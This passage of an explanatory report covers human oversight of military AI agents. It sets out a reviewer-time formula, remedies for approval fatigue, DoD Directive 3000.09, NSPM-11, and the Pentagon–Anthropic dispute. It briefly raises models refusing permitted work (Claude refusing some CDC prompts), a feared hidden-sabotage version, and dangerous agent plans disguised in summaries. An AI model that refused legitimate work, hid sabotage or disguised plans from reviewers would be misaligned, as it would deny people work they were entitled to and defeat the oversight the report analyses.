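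Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code, so looking longer might not have been enough to catch the missed defects. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A company that judges supervision by clicks and keystrokes could therefore reward people who are less likely to catch defects.

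### Seconds per recommendation

The time a reviewer has for each recommendation can be worked out as follows:

Seconds per recommendation = 3,600 × number of reviewers × share of their time spent reviewing ÷ recommendations per hour

Suppose a headquarters has five reviewers who each spend half their time checking an agent's recommendations. Together they have 9,000 seconds of checking time an hour:

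| Recommendations per hour | Time for each | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 10.7 minutes | About as long as participants spent on coding tasks where they caught the defect |
| 150 | 60 seconds | About as long as the Patriot crew had |
| 900 | 10 seconds | The time limit in the easier aircraft rounds |

These tasks differ in difficulty, so the table cannot show how long a reviewer needs for a military recommendation. It does show how quickly a reviewer's job changes as the rate rises, even under the same rule requiring human approval. The US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not set a minimum review time.

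Reviewers also have less time than average for each recommendation during busy periods. If 30 of the 150 recommendations arrive within five minutes and cannot wait, each gets only 25 seconds. Staff cuts have a similar effect. If 20 people using Maven handle as many targets as 2,000 once did, each target gets a hundredth as much staff time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the general problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a visible failure.

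A headquarters can also use the formula to set a limit. If a careful check takes three minutes, these five reviewers can handle 50 recommendations an hour. Beyond that, the headquarters has to add reviewers, reduce the number of recommendations, or openly decide to let some through unchecked.

### Do the remedies work?

Training seems to help, but it matters what people learn. In the coding study, participants fixed 51% of hidden defects in the second round, after seeing their results from the first. Every participant received this feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Supervisors may therefore need to stay skilled at the work itself, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that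 they regularly do it without AI.

The army's record with Patriot is less encouraging. After 2003 the army accepted that the system could be wrong and taught crews how to question it. But Hawley found in 2017 that the army had not made training much longer and crews still changed jobs before they became experts. Similar errors still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

Another remedy is to ask for fewer, more important approvals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of checking every action. It lists alternatives, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging irreversible actions. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single requests, but this does not show that they caught more errors. A plan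 also cannot cover everything the agent will discover later, and an attacker may be able to make a dangerous plan look harmless in a summary.

Supervisors can also practise refusing if someone plants errors among the real proposals. Airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. The coding study suggests that planted errors would have to be frequent. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are very small, but the results make it doubtful that an annual exercise would keep people alert all year. The exercises also need to vary, because Patriot crews who had mostly practised set drills were poorly prepared for anything unfamiliar.

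A limit on the rate of recommendations gives reviewers more time, but the evidence that this reduces errors is indirect. Participants in the coding study chose how long to spend, so the more careful ones may have taken longer and caught more errors. A strict limit could also be fatal in a mass missile attack. Hawley accepts that such an attack calls for a high level of automation, and that people who supervise too closely during one could be overwhelmed.

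An armed force could instead decide in advance when and where crews may use automatic mode, and practise switching between modes. Improvising after an accident can weaken its defences. After the F-18 was shot down, the US Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes this as effectively taking Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

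### Compared with what?

People make many mistakes without machines. The young adults in the public sample got only 52% of their practice identifications right, with no time limit and nothing hidden. That is barely better than a coin toss, so even a mediocre algorithm could have helped them.

Distrusting a system when it is right can also cause deaths. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding uses the same case as evidence of flawed software development. Both accounts can be true if the system had the right information but presented it badly.

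A fair comparison would test people alone, the machine alone and both together on the same cases. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors corrects 15. But if the reviewer also wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 good recommendations, that adds 19 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 54.

The review might still be worthwhile, because a commander can often reconsider a target but cannot undo a strike. The comparison should therefore weigh errors by the harm they do, and it should also use a realistic mix of cases. A test in which half the contacts are hostile would poorly represent conditions over Iraq and Kuwait in 2003, when friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles Patriot had to stop by more than 4,000 to one.

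## Which limits on military AI are being written in, and which are being dropped?

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. The directive is internal policy, so the department's leaders can change it without Congress. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered them to update it. By then Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told officials to stop accepting AI suppliers' own limits on military use. Anthropic had refused to drop two such limits and was fighting the department in court. Congress and a UN arms conference are working on limits too, but more slowly.

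### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, signed the directive in November 2012. It requires developers to test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent trying to defeat it. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time its commander intended must stop or request instructions from an operator. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before full development begins and before units receive them.

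Semi-autonomous weapons, which can attack only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, do not need this senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack, much as Patriot does in automatic mode.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon. It also does not require a person to approve each shot, because a commander can exercise judgment when deciding where and when to release a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that in 2016 American diplomats described the directive's phrase about human judgment as deliberately vague, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation.

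Gregory Allen, a former official in the Pentagon's AI office, wrote in 2022 that many people in the department nonetheless believed the directive banned autonomous weapons. The confusion could easily have arisen if programme managers designed semi-autonomous weapons to avoid two rounds of senior review. After a few years of this, the review requirement would look much like a ban.

The department reissued the directive in January 2023, partly to clear this up. Michael Horowitz, who developed his theory of adoption capacity before he joined the Pentagon, led the work. The new version created a working group to help programmes through the review, added the department's ethical principles for AI, and extended the defensive exemption to supervised weapons that protect drones.

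This confusion continued into June 2026, when a department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator once activated, and it describes how to get one approved. The misreading may have kept some weapons more restrained than the text required. If so, that restraint was a habit, and explaining the policy accurately could end it without a rule change.

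### Weapons and agents that strain the definitions

Some weapons are semi-autonomous only because their users choose to run them that way. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether it attacked. A unit under pressure could presumably change that practice much faster than engineers could modify the drone.

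The phrase "specific target group" is also hard to apply. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive is unclear about whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks nearby. If they may, the operator has in effect approved an area and a type of vehicle, and the drones choose the targets.

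AI agents that help plan attacks are an even worse fit, because they may never control a weapon. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped with about 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of this year's war in Iran. Early in the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because old data listed it as a military site. Nothing published shows that AI caused that mistake, but an agent could pass a similar error along to a commander, and a review that covers only the missile would not find it.

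### The June 2026 memorandum

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026, ordering the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives the memorandum's text.

The department does not appear to have published an updated directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline, or finished a version without releasing it. A 2023 law requires it to tell Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members could know before the public does. Until the text is public, outsiders cannot tell whether the update tightens the rules, loosens them or mostly clarifies definitions.

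The memorandum both adds and drops limits. It requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy. It bars the use of AI to censor speech or carry out unlawful surveillance. It also limits suppliers, rather than the armed forces, by ordering officials to make sure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval.

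NSPM-11 also rescinded President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance had banned specific uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The new memorandum protects civil liberties in general terms and does not mention nuclear weapons. The Constitution still applies, and the Pentagon separately promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. But it is easier to check compliance with a clear list of forbidden uses than with a general duty to respect the law.

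### Does a yearly review protect a norm?

There is a good case for reviewing the directive regularly, because nobody writing it in 2012 could have planned for agents that draft a strike plan. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be outdated within six months. Horowitz worries less about the text's age because he wrote the 2023 version to adapt to new technology and expects the armed forces to want reliable weapons anyway.

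Frequent changes could also weaken the directive. Armed forces take years to absorb a major change in doctrine, so if the directive changed substantially each year, a unit could still be learning the 2026 rules when the 2029 version came out. A weapon could pass its first review under one version and its second under another.

Each review also gives officials a chance to loosen the rules a little. A reviewer who compares each draft only with last year's text could repeat the mistake NASA made with shuttle damage. The memorandum increases this risk because it requires the directive to be consistent with a policy whose first aim is faster adoption.

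But the order requires the department only to review the directive each year, not to change it. The department could leave the requirements for judgment, testing and senior approval alone and revise only the definitions and examples. Publishing every revision beside the 2012 text would let Congress see how much the rules had changed. Without something like this, a yearly review probably does more to keep the directive current than to protect it.

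### "Any lawful use"

Hegseth stated his priorities more directly in the Department of War's January 2026 strategy memo, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. The memo does not define the word, so he may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices. Either way, he told officials to accept the risk of imperfect alignment when they could not reduce both risks.

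The comparison is hard to defend as a general rule. A delay in getting a better report-writing model does little harm, and so do most of that model's mistakes. With a system that recommends targets, both delays and mistakes can kill people. Which is worse depends on how often the system fails and what the enemy is doing, and the memo contains no figures on either.

Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. AI companies normally attach a usage policy, which lists things customers may not do with a model. The new clause lets the department use the model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy would normally forbid it.

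The effect is greatest where no statute specifically covers a use. Suppose a supplier forbids customers to let its model select human targets without a person's approval. No US statute specifically prohibits that use. Once the supplier accepts the clause, the remaining limits are the general law of war and Directive 3000.09. The department can rewrite the directive by itself, whereas changing the supplier's limit required both parties to agree.

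The department has a reasonable argument for the clause. Officers in combat cannot consult several companies' terms of service, and a supplier might interpret a vague rule differently after an operation than before it. The public can also vote out a president but not a chief executive. But the supplier usually knows more than the department does about how its model fails, and "lawful" is a low standard for a technology that legislators have hardly begun to regulate.

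### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic was already an important military supplier when the dispute began. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

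Anthropic's policy for the department already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company was also concerned that AI makes it possible to surveil Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred.

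Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, objected to terms that would restrict the department more than the law does. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

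On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as vital to it.

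Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The day after, Michael sent Anthropic new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

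Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures within weeks and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet one law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary.

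Much of the California case was about whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. Michael had warned that the company might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and could not see what the department asked the model to do. The government then argued that a future version might contain hidden sabotage. This is at least technically possible, but the same is true of a model from any supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models and relied on its distrust of Anthropic in particular.

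On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the other law. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges had suggested that unpredictable models and distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the label (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and permitted (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

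That fear had some basis, because developers do train models to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a buyer can look for refusals like that. The department and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before using it, and the California judge noted that the government never explained why such tests would miss a hidden change.

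On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse expects the full court to rehear it, because that court has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

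The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. By September it was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, with a target of October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Neither court was asked to decide whether the two limits were wise. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier, so even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to accept the company's terms. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in the appeals court, argues that a company may decline military business but should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. The two sides are closer on that point than the insults suggest, since Amodei had offered to leave, but they disagree about what the government may do to a company that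 refuses.

### Why the limits moved into contracts

The army could write its own rules for Patriot because officers and military engineers understood the system, even if they did not always act on what they knew. With a commercial AI model, the supplier holds much of that knowledge. The political scientist Andreas Kruck and colleagues study what happens when states depend on outside experts. Governments want suppliers that are both highly competent and easy to control, but usually have to trade one for the other. An expert company can resist control because it has knowledge and other customers, while a company that the state controls tightly may be less capable.

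This trade-off helps explain why contracts now contain norms that an armed force would once have put in a manual. Anthropic used its own training and testing of Claude to judge what the model could do safely, and passed that judgment on through its usage policy. The department could accept Anthropic's limits along with its expertise, or insist on control and risk losing the company as a supplier.

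Events after the designation also fit the theory. In April 2026, a month after calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk, the government was discussing how to use the company's new Mythos model, offered for defensive cybersecurity work. News reports indicated that the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The government seems to have valued control less and competence more when it could not get similar models elsewhere.

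The theory is less useful for predicting who will win a particular dispute. That depends on how many good alternatives the buyer has, and the Pentagon had several. To preserve those alternatives, NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from a range of suppliers and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that wants to limit the military use of its models therefore has more leverage if its competitors want the same limit, because otherwise the Pentagon can buy from them.

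Even an accepted contract limit would have been weak protection in this case, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. It would have learned of a violation only through a leak, an honest customer or a dispute. The coded locks on nuclear weapons, by contrast, did not rely on the user's good faith. Still, unlike an internal directive, a contract gives someone outside the chain of command the right to object.

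### Who can waive a test?

Pressure for speed is most likely to affect testing. From the start, Directive 3000.09 has let the deputy secretary waive the senior review of a weapon in urgent cases, although lawyers must still check that the weapon is legal. This is sensible in a war because one senior person has to take responsibility for the exception.

The January memo created a much broader route to waivers through its Barrier Removal Board. The board can waive non-statutory requirements, which appear to include the directive's testing rules. The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or to say what should replace a test it removes.

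Federal law still requires a major weapons programme to pass realistic operational tests before it goes into full production. But the law covers large equipment purchases, and an office that adapts a commercial model or builds an agent in a few weeks may never reach the threshold. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the Pentagon's independent operational testing office to 46 staff, about half its previous size.

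NSPM-11, by contrast, requires rigorous testing of AI across the national security agencies and gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods. A presidential memorandum outranks one from the defense secretary, so a tester could cite NSPM-11 against a waiver. But it doesn't set a minimum number of trials or an acceptable error rate, so an official in a hurry could claim that a short test was rigorous enough.

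The department told the courts that it feared hidden changes in new versions of a model. Careful testing is the obvious way to find them, but the memo's 30-day target for deploying new models leaves little time for it, especially if the same testers have to examine several suppliers' models.

### Limits in Congress

A statute would be harder to waive. The Senate's defence policy bill for 2027 had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June. It would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, forbid using AI to track people or groups in the United States whose activities the Constitution protects, and require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in attacks planned with AI. The first two provisions closely resemble items on the Biden list that NSPM-11 rescinded.

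The bill would also turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The department would have to report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress. These reports may be the most useful part, since members of Congress cannot judge a safety rule without knowing when it failed.

The bill does not define human judgment more clearly than the directive does, so the department could still meet the requirement with one overworked reviewer. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by putting human responsibility for the use of force into law. That would stop a defense secretary from deleting the principle, but officials would still decide what it requires of a headquarters that receives 150 recommendations an hour.

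Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June asking what the department was considering for the new directive. About a week later, he had not received an answer. He worried mainly that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war, a concern that no amount of testing would address.

### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

British policy is a little more restrictive than the American directive. A 2022 Ministry of Defence paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has also joined a 1977 treaty, an addition to the Geneva Conventions, that requires it to check whether any new weapon would be illegal. The United States has not ratified that treaty and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Leaving the treaty would take Britain at least a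 year, but the treaty requires only a legal review. The promise of human involvement is in the 2022 paper, which ministers could rewrite quickly.

NATO's 2021 principles change slowly because every member has to agree. They are also general enough that a member can tighten or loosen its own rules and still claim to follow the principles.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013, under a treaty on conventional weapons, but disagreements over definitions have held back progress. UN leaders had hoped for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. Instead, on 21 November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed only to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text.

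Governments have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. These talks work by consensus, so either country can block a text it dislikes. The most likely result is wording that both accept, possibly as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Even vague rules might help if they required governments to review new weapons and report accidents, because others could then ask whether they had done so.

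The Pentagon is supposed to review its own directive at least twice before the UN text is due, and suppliers will have released many new models by then. The armed forces may also have trained thousands of people to work with agents by late 2028, and their governments will be less willing to accept a rule that makes them start again.

At present, the limits that are easiest to change are the ones that bear most directly on daily work:

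| Limit | Where it is written | Who can change or waive it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment over autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Defense secretary or deputy | Weeks or months; yearly review |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | Deputy secretary can waive it in urgent cases | Days |
| Tests required only by department policy | Directives and other internal rules | Barrier Removal Board | At a monthly meeting |
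| No supplier may disable or secretly alter military AI | NSPM-11 | President | At once |
| Suppliers' bans on particular uses | Contracts and usage policies | Supplier and department together, or the department by buying elsewhere | Months |
| Operational testing of major weapons programmes | Federal law | Congress | Usually a year or more |
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Senate defence bill, not yet law in June 2026 | Congress | Usually a year or more once enacted |
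| Human involvement in British weapons | Ministry of Defence policy | British ministers | Weeks or months |
| Legal review of new British weapons | 1977 treaty | Britain, by leaving the treaty | At least a year |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | NATO's AI strategy | All members together | Years |
| International rules on autonomous weapons | No text yet | Governments in the UN talks, by consensus | Two years to draft, longer to take effect |
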